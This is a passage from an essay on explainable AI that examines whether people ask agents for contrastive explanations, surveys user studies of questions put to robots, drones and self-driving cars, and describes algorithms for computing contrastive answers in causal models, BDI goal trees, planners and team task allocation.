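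People don't always look for causes by comparison, however. McGill and Klein (1993) distinguished contrastive reasoning, in which someone compares an episode with other cases to find what is distinctive about it, from counterfactual reasoning, in which someone asks whether the event would have happened without a particular factor. Their two experiments suggest that people are more likely to reason contrastively when nobody has proposed a cause, but may reason counterfactually when they have a specific cause to judge. A coordinator who asks "Why the bank?" is probably comparing the bank with other places, while one who asks "Is it because of the river?" may want to know whether the drone would have gone there anyway.

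In 2017, Chin-Parker and Cantelon studied how people respond when asked for an explanation. Participants learning about categories of robots either described the robots or explained why a robot belonged to its category. Miller reports that those who described the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those who explained concentrated on features that distinguished one category from another. One reading is that the contrast between categories shaped the explanations even though it stayed implicit. However, Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, argue that explaining leads learners to look for unifying patterns. Someone looking for a pattern that covers a whole category could settle on the same features without thinking of the contrast.

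### How the claim reached AI

Miller's survey brought this research to the attention of people who build AI systems. He reviewed more than 250 social science publications on explanation, presented a smaller selection, and drew four main findings. The first is that explanations are contrastive. He also concluded that people select a few causes in a biased way, that citing causes works better than citing probabilities, and that explanations are social, because the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to believe. Later research has built on the first finding, including *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025).

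Much of the support for that finding is theoretical. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, says only that most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists in the field "assert" that all why-questions are contrastive. In most of the experiments, as in those above, researchers supply the event and usually the question, then study the answers. There are far fewer records of what people ask unprompted. The clearest that Miller cites come from a series of user studies by Brian Lim and Anind Dey on applications that respond to the user's situation, where "Why not...?" was a common question. These studies are good evidence that people ask for contrasts, but they fall well short of supporting Miller's statement that people request only contrastive explanations.

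According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the survey gives substantial empirical support for the view that contrastive explanations are useful in practice. The paper also notes that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts whether all causal explanations are contrastive. The usefulness of contrastive explanations does not establish premise 1, since a comparison can help someone who had none in mind.

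### Askers without an alternative

A newcomer may ask why without expecting anything in particular. Suppose a volunteer on their first day in the van sees the drone flying low over the bank and asks why. The volunteer doesn't know how drones search, so has no other flight path in mind for the drone to compare with this one. Miller suggests treating such questions as "why this rather than the normal case?" An explanation of a glaucoma diagnosis, for example, would compare the patient with typical people who don't have the disease. The drone could similarly say that it normally flies higher but has come down because of the mist. This might be a good answer, but the contrast came from the drone rather than the volunteer.

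A short contrastive answer can name the right difference and still fail to explain the event to a listener who doesn't already know the mechanism. Hilton imagines someone who knows nothing about rockets asking why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 and being told that it took off in cold weather. The cold did distinguish that launch from others, but the answer makes no sense until the person learns that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that rubber loses its flexibility in the cold.

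Other people ask because they want the mechanism. Van Bouwel and Weber also recognise "plain fact" questions, which, unlike their three kinds of contrast, have no foil. They think people ask these out of curiosity, and that the answer should trace an unbroken causal chain to the event. Hart and Honoré likewise observed that scientists tend to ask why things happen as they normally do. An engineer who asks why the drone stays level in a gust wants to hear how it senses the tilt and how the rotors correct it. Most of that machinery also runs on a calm day, so an answer covering only what the gust changed would leave out most of what the engineer wants to know.

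A defender of premise 1 could still suggest a foil here afterwards, such as the drone tipping over, but that wouldn't be evidence that the engineer had it in mind. Some people also ask without being puzzled, such as a teacher setting an exam or a supervisor checking that the drone has interpreted its orders correctly.

The premise is most plausible for the coordinator in the middle of a search, who knows the valley, has a plan and sees the drone depart from it. It is much less plausible for a trainee, or for an engineer reconstructing a crash the next morning. The same drone may have to answer questions from all three.

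## What people working with an agent need explained, and when

An *explanation need* is a gap between what a person knows and what they must know to do their part of the joint task. People watching the same drone flight can have different explanation needs. A coordinator deciding whether to redirect the drone needs to know whether the reason it is searching the bank still holds. A trainee needs to learn when drones fly low, and an engineer reconstructing a crash needs to find out what failed.

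People ask some questions only out of curiosity and fail to ask others that matter. Dense leaves, for example, block a thermal camera. A coordinator who doesn't know this may send the drone over the wood, hear that it found nobody, and cross the wood off the list. The coordinator badly needed an explanation but didn't ask for one because nothing looked odd.

Records of people's questions are therefore incomplete evidence of what they need. They are better evidence for premise 1, because people wrote these questions themselves instead of interpreting questions that researchers supplied.

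### What people ask

The highest count of contrastive questions comes from a study of automated planning. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and planes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Participants watched each animation repeatedly and wrote down questions until they had no more. Of the 168 questions they wrote, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers counted 151 (90% of the total) as contrastive questions about the plan.

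| What the question asked | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Why the plan included an action | 75 | 45% |
| Why it used one action rather than another | 35 | 21% |
| Why an action came at that time or in that order | 24 | 14% |
| Why it left an action out | 17 | 10% |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | 10% |

The 90% depends on a generous definition. Krarup and colleagues count the questions in the first row as contrastive by adding the foil "rather than not being used". But a contrast between an action and its absence excludes nothing, as Gijsbers noted, so answering these questions requires a full explanation. Without them, the contrastive share falls to 45%. The questions about omitted actions have the same logical form, but they do include what the asker expected to see. Only 35 questions compare one action with another. For instance, one participant asked why the son had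 swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Some of the other participants may have had a specific alternative in mind but not written it down, so 45% could be too low.

People have many kinds of questions for household robots. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who were shown short videos of robots doing chores and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, and sorted them into 12 categories. The largest were details of what the robot did (21.4%), what it was capable of (12.6%) and how well it had performed (10.7%). Why-questions are a separate, smaller category, with less than 10.7% of the total, and contrastive questions such as "Why did you clean the bathroom but not the kitchen?" are only part of it.

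This figure is surprisingly low, because the researchers had asked for questions that would require the robot to explain its behaviour, which almost invites why-questions. Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question, and why-questions had the second-lowest average rating.

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) studied people's questions about self-driving cars in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* They showed 17 people six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen, some of which ended in a crash or a near-crash. Participants believed the car was driving itself and that they could chat with it, but a researcher was typing the answers. They asked over 300 questions. The largest group (23.9%) were questions such as "Was anyone hurt?", from people trying to regain confidence after something had gone wrong. Another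 23.3% concerned what the car could do and how it worked. In 18.5% of the questions, people contested a decision, which the researchers interpret as a desire for contrastive explanations. People seldom asked "why not" or "what if" explicitly.

However, counting contrastive questions by their wording can miss some. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane and learned that it was avoiding a vehicle behind. Their fifth question was whether the car could have pulled into the right lane instead, which has a fact and a foil but no "why". The participant may have thought of the right lane only during the conversation, in which case they had no foil in mind when they asked the first question. Participants asked three or four follow-up questions for every main question, so they had many chances to think of an alternative along the way.

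The three studies differ in what people had already seen. Krarup and colleagues' participants could watch complete plans as often as they liked, so they had little left to ask except why. Even when they could ask anything about the first plan, 65 of their 67 questions were why-questions. A half-minute video of a near-crash doesn't show what was behind the car, whether it hit anything or whether it can carry on. A coordinator's view of a drone is more like that video than like a complete plan.

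Older research supports the demand for contrasts, but with less detail about how common they are. Brian Lim and Anind Dey, whose studies Miller cites as evidence that people ask "why not", first asked people what they wanted to know about an application, and then had others judge particular types of information, including why the application did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do in other circumstances, and how it worked. (With Daniel Avrahami, they also compared how well "why" and "why not" answers help people understand a system, which is a separate matter from what people ask for.)

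Miller also reports that users of a virtual pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases. That finding comes from Haynes, Cohen and Ritter's *Designs for explaining intelligent agents* (2009), which used a study of people's questions to design reusable explanation facilities. The designs cover ontological, mechanistic and operational explanations, which roughly describe what the system consists of, how it works and how to use it. None of these three types is specifically about contrasts.

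In *Explaining Agent Behavior*, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) used the same earlier user study to build explanations for simulated fighter pilots. They adapted seven types of question from general research on how people ask for information. One type, the "expectational" question, is about something that did not happen, such as "Why didn't you fire your missile?" The other six include questions about what a goal is for, how the pilot was able to fire, how many missiles it has and where the enemy is. A user who clicked on one of the pilot's goals could see which alternatives the pilot might have pursued and why it was not pursuing them, along with the goal's purpose and the conditions that had allowed it.

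Recent studies of conversational agents do not settle how often people ask them for contrasts. In *What Are You Really Asking For?*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 40 people learn cardiopulmonary resuscitation from a virtual tutor that they could question freely. When the tutor appeared in the room through augmented reality, learners asked more and longer questions and wanted to understand the concepts, whereas when it appeared on a screen, their questions were more about refining the procedure. In both cases they were asking about resuscitation, not about why the tutor had done something.

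Some agents also influence which questions people ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a planning assistant in which a language model looks at each new step of the user's work and offers one to three relevant questions as buttons. This could help someone who doesn't know what to ask. But a count of the questions in the system's records would include ones the language model suggested as well as ones the user thought of.

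### Needs that a contrast does not meet

People need to know what an agent is doing before they can ask a contrastive question about it. For example, a coordinator must know that a drone is searching the bank before asking why it is searching there rather than in the wood. After getting an answer, the coordinator may still need to know how long the drone will stay there.

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, by Jessie Chen and colleagues, sets out in levels what an agent should show its human partner. The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. The drone's messages in this table are invented.

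| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, state and current action | "I am searching the bank and have 40 minutes of battery left." |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "I started here because the river will cover the bank within the hour." |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain it is | "I should reach the wood by three, but fog may stop me before I finish." |

Contrastive explanations belong mainly at level 2, where they can make the reasoning shorter and more relevant, but they do not replace the other two levels. If the coordinator wants to send a team on foot into the wood before the drone arrives, the level 3 message is the useful one. A passenger in Molaei and colleagues' study who asked "How will you get out of the snow?" also wanted to know what would happen next.

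A correct contrast can also hide how unsure an agent is. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recording of a drone following a ball, the supervisor might have asked why the drone was tracking something instead of continuing its search. The drone could truthfully have answered that it had detected a person, because that was what its detector reported and why it switched. A low confidence score would have given the supervisor a reason to look at the video.

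People also want to know an agent's limits. Wachowiak and colleagues' participants gave their highest importance ratings to questions about how a robot would deal with difficult situations and how it makes sure that it acts correctly. One of the passengers' questions to the car was "Is the lighting good for you to see?" Molaei and colleagues point out that yes or no would be a poor answer, because scattered sunlight can interfere with the car's laser sensors while its radar works in any light. Explaining individual manoeuvres would reveal such a limit only if it determined one of them.

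Finally, an agent may need help or information from the person. After a crash, some participants asked the car "Should I call for assistance?" and "How can I help you?" Chen and colleagues have since extended their model to communication in both directions, because a team also depends on what the agent knows about its human partner. If the drone cannot determine whether anyone has already searched the quarry, it should tell the coordinator.

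Most of these needs could be rephrased as contrasts, but a contrastive explanation would not necessarily meet them. For instance, the coordinator wants to know whether the drone will go to the wood next rather than the quarry. Explaining the difference between the two options would not tell the coordinator which one will happen.

Meeting these needs also requires different records. Wachowiak and colleagues note that to answer truthfully, a robot must log its actions, the state of objects around it and the limits of its abilities. A drone that stores only its reasons for choosing each search area has no record to consult when the coordinator asks what its camera can see.

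### When nobody asks

The coordinator who crossed the wood off the list needed an explanation but didn't know it. In *When to explain*, Krause and Vossen (2020) argue that most research on explaining agents wrongly assumes that users will ask. They list other events that could prompt an agent to explain. The agent may have noticed something urgent that the person has overlooked, or may itself be uncertain. It may detect that the person is confused, believes something different about the situation, disagrees about how to reach the goal, or doesn't trust the agent.

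Some of these are hard to detect. Krause and Vossen suggest that a robot could watch for lowered eyebrows, tightened eyelids or head-scratching, and listen for hesitation. Speakers who say "um" tend to be more uncertain than those who say "uh". A drone over a river bank cannot see its partner's face. It might have a voice channel, but a coordinator who says "um" could be hesitating over something the ground team has just said. Krause and Vossen proposed their list as a basis for future systems and had not yet built it into an agent.

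An agent can decide when to explain itself by predicting what will surprise people, without reading their faces. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people written scenes in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. In one, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door with its hands full. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%.

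Participants also rated the usefulness of explanations on a five-point scale. Explanations that gave the circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the average to 4.06, a longer account of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and stating only the robot's overall goal scored 1.59. People therefore preferred the circumstances that made the difference to both a bare goal and a fuller account. This is some support for premise 2, although participants only rated the explanations and did not have to use them.

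Wang and colleagues turned the finding about surprise into a simple procedure. For every action, the robot keeps a set of actions the user would expect next. If its next action isn't in the set, it explains itself and adds that action to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets will explain everything once. It can also keep separate sets for different users, so someone who didn't hear the original order still gets an explanation.

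The set records which action followed which but not the reason, so the procedure leaves a familiar movement unexplained even when its cause is new. This weakness matters for drones. Suppose a drone descends while searching because of mist, and explains this to the coordinator. Descending is now an expected step after searching, so when the drone descends the next day because a motor is overheating, it gives no explanation.

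Surprise is also a poor guide to when a person needs an explanation if automation masks a problem by compensating for it. The pilots whose automation was compensating for ice on a wing saw nothing surprising until it was nearly too late. For such cases, an agent needs something like Krause and Vossen's urgency trigger, which depends on what the agent has detected rather than on how the person is reacting.

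After an obvious failure, people want an explanation almost regardless of what the robot does. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports an online experiment in which 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. They didn't know that the cup was slightly out of reach. The robot's movements differed across six versions, and in some it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in every version, although the researchers had expected some of these movements to make one less necessary. What they wanted explained depended on what the robot did. When it shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed, and when it did nothing at all, they wanted to know what it had been doing before.

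People also need an explanation when a robot deals with a failure on its own initiative. In *REX* (2024), a study of robots that repair their failures and explain them, people considered explanations essential when the robot had chosen a repair without their knowledge. The explanation let them see that the robot was acting deliberately, since an unexplained repair could look like another malfunction.

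### Timing, workload and the person's role

Every explanation takes attention that the person needs for the task. If the drone describes the mist while the coordinator is listening to an injured walker's position over the radio, the explanation may do more harm than saying nothing. The drone would also interrupt the coordinator if it asked for permission before each change of plan.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reports this drawback for contrastive explanations in particular. Participants, including officers qualified for senior positions on a ship's bridge, supervised an autonomous ship and had to accept or reject the manoeuvres it proposed for avoiding other vessels. The explanations they saw compared each manoeuvre with alternatives. One participant said that the alternatives had helped them decide to accept a manoeuvre. But responses also pointed to a higher workload, probably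 because there was more to take in, and some participants were unsure whether they had enough information to decide. In simple encounters, a display of what the ship was doing was often enough, without an explanation. These impressions do not show whether participants made better decisions, but they suggest that comparisons should be kept for difficult encounters.

Waiting for the person to ask would avoid unwanted explanations, but people may not ask about everything they need to know. In a second study, with 83 people, Molaei and colleagues compared four ways of explaining crashes and near-crashes. One group only watched the videos, a second also read a written account of what the car had done, a third could put questions to a language model, and a fourth had both the account and the questions. The fourth group understood the car's decisions better than those who had only watched and those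 who could only ask. The researchers had added the written account because people in their first study often struggled to ask comprehensive questions, and the weaker result for questions alone suggests that adding it was the right choice.

Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared agents that gave explanations always, on request or never during a virtual search-and-rescue task. They conclude from it that well-timed explanations improve a team's performance. For the coordinator's drone, a reasonable compromise might be to give a one-sentence explanation when it changes its plan and more detail when someone asks. Molaei and colleagues' fourth group received explanations in a similar way, but they had time to read and ask questions at leisure, which a coordinator in the middle of a search does not.

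The right explanation also depends on who receives it. Novices in Wachowiak and colleagues' study asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or the state of the room. People with more experience of robots were more likely to ask how the robot made decisions or would deal with a difficult situation. An agent that learned what to explain from its engineers' questions would therefore be badly prepared for questions from novices.

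Kap (2022) tested differences in role more directly in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In a simulated search and rescue, 46 participants each led a team that included an agent. Kap had first used a questionnaire to find out which style of explanation people preferred in six important situations. The agent then used the style that suited a team leader in each situation for one group, and chose its styles at random for the other.

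Team leaders whose agent used the fitted styles trusted it more, found it easier to understand, were more satisfied with its explanations and felt that it was more aware of them. But Kap found no significant improvement in the team's performance or in the leaders' awareness of the situation. Because the comparison was with random styles, it is also unclear how much of the benefit came from fitting the leader's role. An agent that keeps changing how it explains itself could be annoying whatever the person's role, so a fairer comparison would have been with an agent that used one sensible style throughout.

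*The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024), another Delft master's thesis, tested whether team members benefit from knowing how much an agent trusts them. Forty people worked with an agent that adjusted its behaviour according to its trust in them. The agent described only its behaviour to one group, while to the other it also explained its level of trust and how this had affected its decisions. Guan found no significant difference between the groups in trust, satisfaction or team performance, but a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants who were more satisfied with the explanations trusted the agent more, though this correlation cannot show whether good explanations increased their trust or whether people who already trusted the agent were easier to satisfy.

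## How an agent computes a contrastive answer

Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a contrastive answer must give a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's case. Researchers have devised several ways for a program to find such a cause. They suit different agents because they use different information, such as a tree of goals, a description of the available actions or an estimate of future reward. Most of them start from a foil that the person has named.

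### A causal definition

Miller rewrote Lipton's condition using *structural models*, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had used to define causes. A structural model is a set of variables with equations that calculate some variables from others. Some variables, such as whether the river is rising, get their values from outside the model. For the search drone, one equation might set the bank's urgency to 9 if the river is rising and to 3 if it is steady, and another might set the drone's destination to the place with the highest urgency. The equations run in only one direction, so a change in the river can change the destination, but manually sending the drone to the wood does not make the river fall. To work out what would have happened under other circumstances, a program fixes a variable at a different value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

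In this framework, a variable's value is a cause of an outcome if changing it would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while some other variables kept their actual values. When several variables would have to change together, each is a partial cause.

A contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variable, one belonging to the fact and the other to the foil. When the foil is hypothetical, the pair must meet four conditions:

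1. The first value helped to cause the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. The second value would have helped to cause the foil in some other situation that the model allows.
4. The two values are different.

A fifth condition requires the answer to include every variable that passes the other four.

Miller introduces the idea with a program that correctly labels a photograph of a crow. Someone asks why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie". They can already see that the animal is a bird, so mentioning its beak and feathers doesn't help. For simplicity, suppose the program checks four features and outputs "unknown" unless all four match a bird on its list.

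| Feature | This photograph | What "magpie" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | Yes | Yes |
| Feathers | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Black | Black and white |
| Wingspan | Smaller | Larger |

Each feature of the photograph is a cause of the label "crow", since changing any one of them would turn the label into "unknown". Each feature in the last column would likewise help to cause the label "magpie". The beak and the feathers fail condition 4 because they are the same in both columns. That leaves colour and wingspan, so the answer is that this bird is black all over with the smaller wingspan, whereas a magpie would be partly white with a larger one. (Crows usually have the larger wingspan in reality, but Miller's example gives it to the magpie.)

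Changing the colour alone would produce an unknown bird, not a magpie. Miller proves that if a program has found all the differences, replacing the actual values with the foil's will produce the foil. A programmer can therefore test an answer by making every change it implies and checking that the result is the foil.

An explainer can sometimes give a contrastive answer with very little information. In Miller's formal example, a program labels an insect a bee rather than a fly. Someone who knows only how many wings the insect has can't say what made it a bee, but can still say that it has four wings and a fly would have two.

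If both cases happened, condition 3 becomes simpler. Suppose the program labelled one photograph "crow" and another "magpie", and someone asks why the labels differ. The program doesn't need to construct a situation in which the label would have been "magpie", because the second photograph is one, and it can look up what caused that label. The answer is the same as before. But with two actual cases, the difference may be in an equation instead of a feature. For example, a drone that flew to the wood on Monday and to the bank on Tuesday, in identical conditions, may have had a software update overnight that changed an equation.

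Miller gets from a contrastive cause to an explanation by removing whatever the listener already knows, which can leave nothing. Suppose the drone flies to its charger rather than to the wood, and the person asking knows that it never sets off on a low battery. They could work out that the battery is low, so by Miller's definition there is nothing left to explain. If they don't know the rule about batteries, the rule becomes the explanation. The definition is too strict in the first case, because it assumes people have already drawn every conclusion that their knowledge supports. A busy coordinator may know the rule and still need to be told that the battery is low.

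Miller's definition defines a correct answer for any agent whose causal structure the explainer knows. It is reasonable to assume that knowledge for a program with a few dozen written rules, but not for a large neural network. The definition also requires that the foil could have happened. If a coordinator asks why the drone didn't search underwater, there is no difference to find, and the drone should reply that it can't search there.

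### Filtering a BDI agent's reasons

A BDI agent is a good candidate for contrastive explanation because its programmers have already written down its goals and the conditions for pursuing them. Winikoff represents these as a *goal-plan tree*. Some goals in the tree require the agent to carry out everything beneath them, in a fixed order or in any order. Others offer a choice, and the agent carries out one of the options. In Winikoff's example, an agent in an office wants coffee:

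- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **From the kitchen**, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one): take its own, or take a colleague's
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - **From Ann's office**, if Ann is in (do in order)
    - Go to the office, get a coffee pod, get the coffee
  - **From the shop**, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

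The kitchen coffee is free but poor, Ann's is free and decent, and the shop's is good but expensive. One day Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

To give a full explanation, the algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting three kinds of reason. *Desires* are the goals that the action served. The algorithm leaves out goals that only offer a choice, since "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". *Beliefs* are the conditions that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options. *Valuings* are preferences, which the algorithm cites when the agent passed over another available option. For the staff card, this produces six reasons.

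If the person asks why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, the algorithm finds the lowest node in the tree that lies above both actions, which is the choice between cards. It keeps only the reasons that concern this choice or anything below it on the branch the agent took.

| Reason | Kind | Own card rather than a colleague's |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | Dropped: either card would serve this goal |
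| It had its own card | Belief | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Belief | Dropped: both options needed this |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | Dropped: this affected an earlier choice |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | Dropped: this affected an earlier choice |

The two remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that card to using someone else's. The filter also drops the conditions for any actions that came before the one in question. Winikoff justifies this using Grice's maxims, since a person surprised by an earlier action would have asked about that action instead.

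When the person names no foil, the algorithm has to consider every valid one. A valid foil is something the agent could have done instead of the fact. Checking this directly would mean exploring all the ways the agent might have behaved, so Winikoff instead checks that the fact and the foil lie on different branches of the same choice, and that each is a possible first step along its branch. The coffee agent could have begun by taking a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office or walking to the shop, so these are the three valid foils.

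The algorithm then works out the answer for each valid foil and combines the answers, keeping every reason that appears in any of them. An agent that chose only one foil could choose the wrong one and leave out the reason the person wanted, but the combined answer will include that reason as long as the person's foil is in the tree.

Applying Winikoff's definitions to the other foils in the coffee example shows that this caution can lengthen the answer. When the foil is walking to the shop, the lowest point above both actions is the top of the tree, so the filter removes nothing and all six reasons remain. The combined answer to a plain "why?" is therefore as long as the full explanation. The answer shrinks from six reasons to two only if the person mentions the colleague's card.

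The shop answer also includes irrelevant reasons. Ann's absence would have neither helped nor hindered buying coffee at the shop, so it can't explain the choice between the kitchen and the shop. Lipton's test would remove this reason, but the algorithm keeps it because it selects reasons by their position in the tree without checking each one against the foil.

To find out how much shorter contrastive answers usually are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 goals and actions, up to five levels and two to five branches at each goal, which roughly matches a published tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive answer for each valid foil. The median contrastive answer stopped growing once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, so longer explanations were shortened more. Contrastive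 answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

This is good evidence for the part of premise 2 that concerns length, at least for BDI agents. But each comparison used a single foil, as if the person had stated it, so the results don't show how long the combined answers to a plain "why?" would be. (Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, which is a separate matter from their length.)

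The algorithm needs the tree and a record of which conditions held when the agent made its choice. It can't give a reason that the programmers left out of the tree. An answer that states only a preference, such as "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee", can also leave the user asking why, since it omits the fact that the kitchen coffee is free. Winikoff notes that programmers can make these answers more precise by adding the effects of each option on things the agent values, such as money.

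### Trying out the alternative

A planner has no ready-made list of reasons to choose from, and the advantage of one action over another may depend on everything that follows in the plan. Krarup and colleagues therefore answer a question about a foil by trying the foil out. Their system turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem and runs the same planner again. It then shows the new plan beside the old one and highlights the differences.

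In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, must put away two pallets. Six shelves stand in a ring, only one robot can be at a shelf at a time, and a shelf must be set up by a robot before either robot can store a pallet on it. In the original plan, Tom sets up the shelves while Jerry moves both pallets, and the job takes 20.003 units of time. But Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it.

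To make Tom load the second pallet, the system adds a new fact to the problem, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", which only that action can make true. It then makes this fact a goal, so every successful plan has to include the action. The new plan takes 23.502 units. The user learns that Tom could load the pallet, but that the whole job would then take about three and a half units longer.

The two plans also show where the time goes. Tom can't set up a shelf while holding a pallet, so he prepares the second pallet's destination first and then comes back for the pallet. Meanwhile, Jerry needs to deliver the first pallet to the shelf where Tom is loading the second, and waits at the next shelf for 11 units until Tom has gone. Lipton's condition would count this delay as part of the explanation, but the system leaves the user to find it in the plans.

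Still, a person often most needs to know what would happen under the foil. If the coordinator asks why the drone didn't begin with the wood, the planner can generate a plan that puts the wood first. That plan might show that the river would cover the bank before the drone got there, and the coordinator can then judge whether that matters. If the original plan was not the best available, the new plan may even be better, and the coordinator can adopt it.

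Users can also ask a series of questions, each adding a constraint to the earlier ones. This helps with questions the planner's vocabulary doesn't cover. The warehouse planner has no term for the time between two events, so a user can't directly ask why the first pallet takes so long to arrive. But the user can force loading and delivery closer together, one constraint at a time, and see how the rest of the plan changes.

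The method can satisfy a constraint without addressing what the user wanted to know. Krarup and colleagues consider a user who asks why Tom doesn't set up the fourth shelf. When the planner is forced to include this action, it sends Tom to set up the shelf and then carries on as before, without using it. The job takes 23.004 units, but the user doesn't find out whether the shelf could have been useful. The researchers also tried a stricter constraint that required the action to contribute to reaching a goal. In the resulting plan, Tom puts the first pallet down on the fourth shelf, immediately picks it up again and carries on, and the job takes 29.003 units. This plan uses the shelf, but not in the way a user would have had in mind.

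Sometimes the planner finds no plan that includes the foil. This may mean that the foil is impossible or that the planner failed to find a way, and the system does not indicate which. Replanning also takes time. In most of their timing tests, Krarup and colleagues allowed the planner three minutes per question, but a coordinator during a search may have half a minute.

The method needs a description of the actions and a planner it can rerun, but not access to the planner's inner workings. It can therefore show that the foil is worse according to the description, but not how the planner ruled it out, or whether the planner evaluated it at all.

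### Answering a teammate who disputes the work

Trying out the foil is harder when it affects other people, because they may object to it. *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a system that divides tasks among a team. When someone complains about the result, the system defends it by working out how the rest of the team would respond to the alternative.

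In their example, two people share five tasks. The system gives tasks 2 and 5 to one of them, here called Beth, and the other three to her teammate, here called Carl. Beth thinks that task 5 is as much work as all the others together, and asks why she can't do that one alone. The system replies with a *negotiation tree*, a forecast of the bargaining that would follow:

1. Beth proposes to do only task 5, and the proposal is unacceptable to the others.
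2. The system offers her tasks 4 and 5, and this offer fails too.
3. Carl proposes that she do tasks 2, 4 and 5, and everyone has to accept.

Beth would end up with one more task than in the original allocation, so she is better off leaving it alone.

The system uses the same reasoning to choose the allocation. It simulates the team members making offers in turn and works backwards from the last possible offer. At each stage, a person accepts an offer only if holding out would get them nothing better. Nobody could improve the resulting allocation for themselves by bargaining. Zahedi and colleagues prove that the system can therefore always answer this kind of complaint.

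They tested the system on 38 students who imagined dividing up restaurant cooking and a class project, and on 40 more who imagined writing a paper with a colleague. The allocation seemed fair to 84% of participants for the cooking and 86% for the class project, but only 55% for the paper. People who objected in the first two scenarios compared the negotiation tree with two other explanations. One was only an assertion that the others would reject the alternative and that the team might do badly, and the other was a list of everybody's costs for every possible allocation. These participants found the negotiation tree the most convincing of the three but no easier to understand. Very few people made this comparison, since fewer than one in six had objected in either scenario.

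A convincing answer of this kind may still not address the complaint, because Beth learns only that she would lose the argument, and she may have been asking whether the division is fair. The forecast also depends on accurate estimates of how burdensome each task is for each person. If the system's estimate of how much Carl dislikes task 4 is wrong, the bargaining it describes would never take place.

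### Correcting the person's picture of the task

Beth complained because she had misjudged how hard Carl's tasks were, and the negotiation tree replaced her estimates with the system's figures. Zahedi and colleagues regard this as a form of *model reconciliation*, in which an agent explains a plan by correcting the false beliefs that make it look wrong.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a robot called Fetch, which can topple over if it moves with its arm outstretched. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know that Fetch can topple expects the same plan without the tucking, and wonders why the robot is wasting time. The explanation is that Fetch must tuck in its arm before it can move. Once the person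 knows this, they also judge the robot's plan to be the best one.

To put this precisely, let π be the robot's plan and M the person's model of the task, meaning their beliefs about the starting situation, the goal and what each action requires and does. A *complete* explanation is a set of corrections that turns M into a new model M′ in which

cost of π in M′ = lowest cost of any plan in M′.

Each correction must bring the person's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one under the corrected model. Their program tries single corrections first, then combinations of two, and so on until it finds such a set. In four test problems about a planetary rover, the person's model differed from the robot's in ten places, but one or two corrections were enough.

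The plan must be at least as good as every alternative in the corrected model, so this kind of explanation covers any foil the person might have in mind, and the agent doesn't have to guess which. But it may include corrections that matter only for alternatives the person would never have considered. If the person has named a foil, the plan has to beat only that one, and the explanation may need fewer corrections.

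The shortest explanation can also stop working when the person learns something new. Suppose they later discover that Fetch must lower its body before moving. They don't know that tucking in the arm lowers the body automatically, so the plan seems to be missing a step. A longer explanation would have prevented this by telling them both that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking in the arm lowers it. The plan would then continue to make sense whatever else they learned about the robot.

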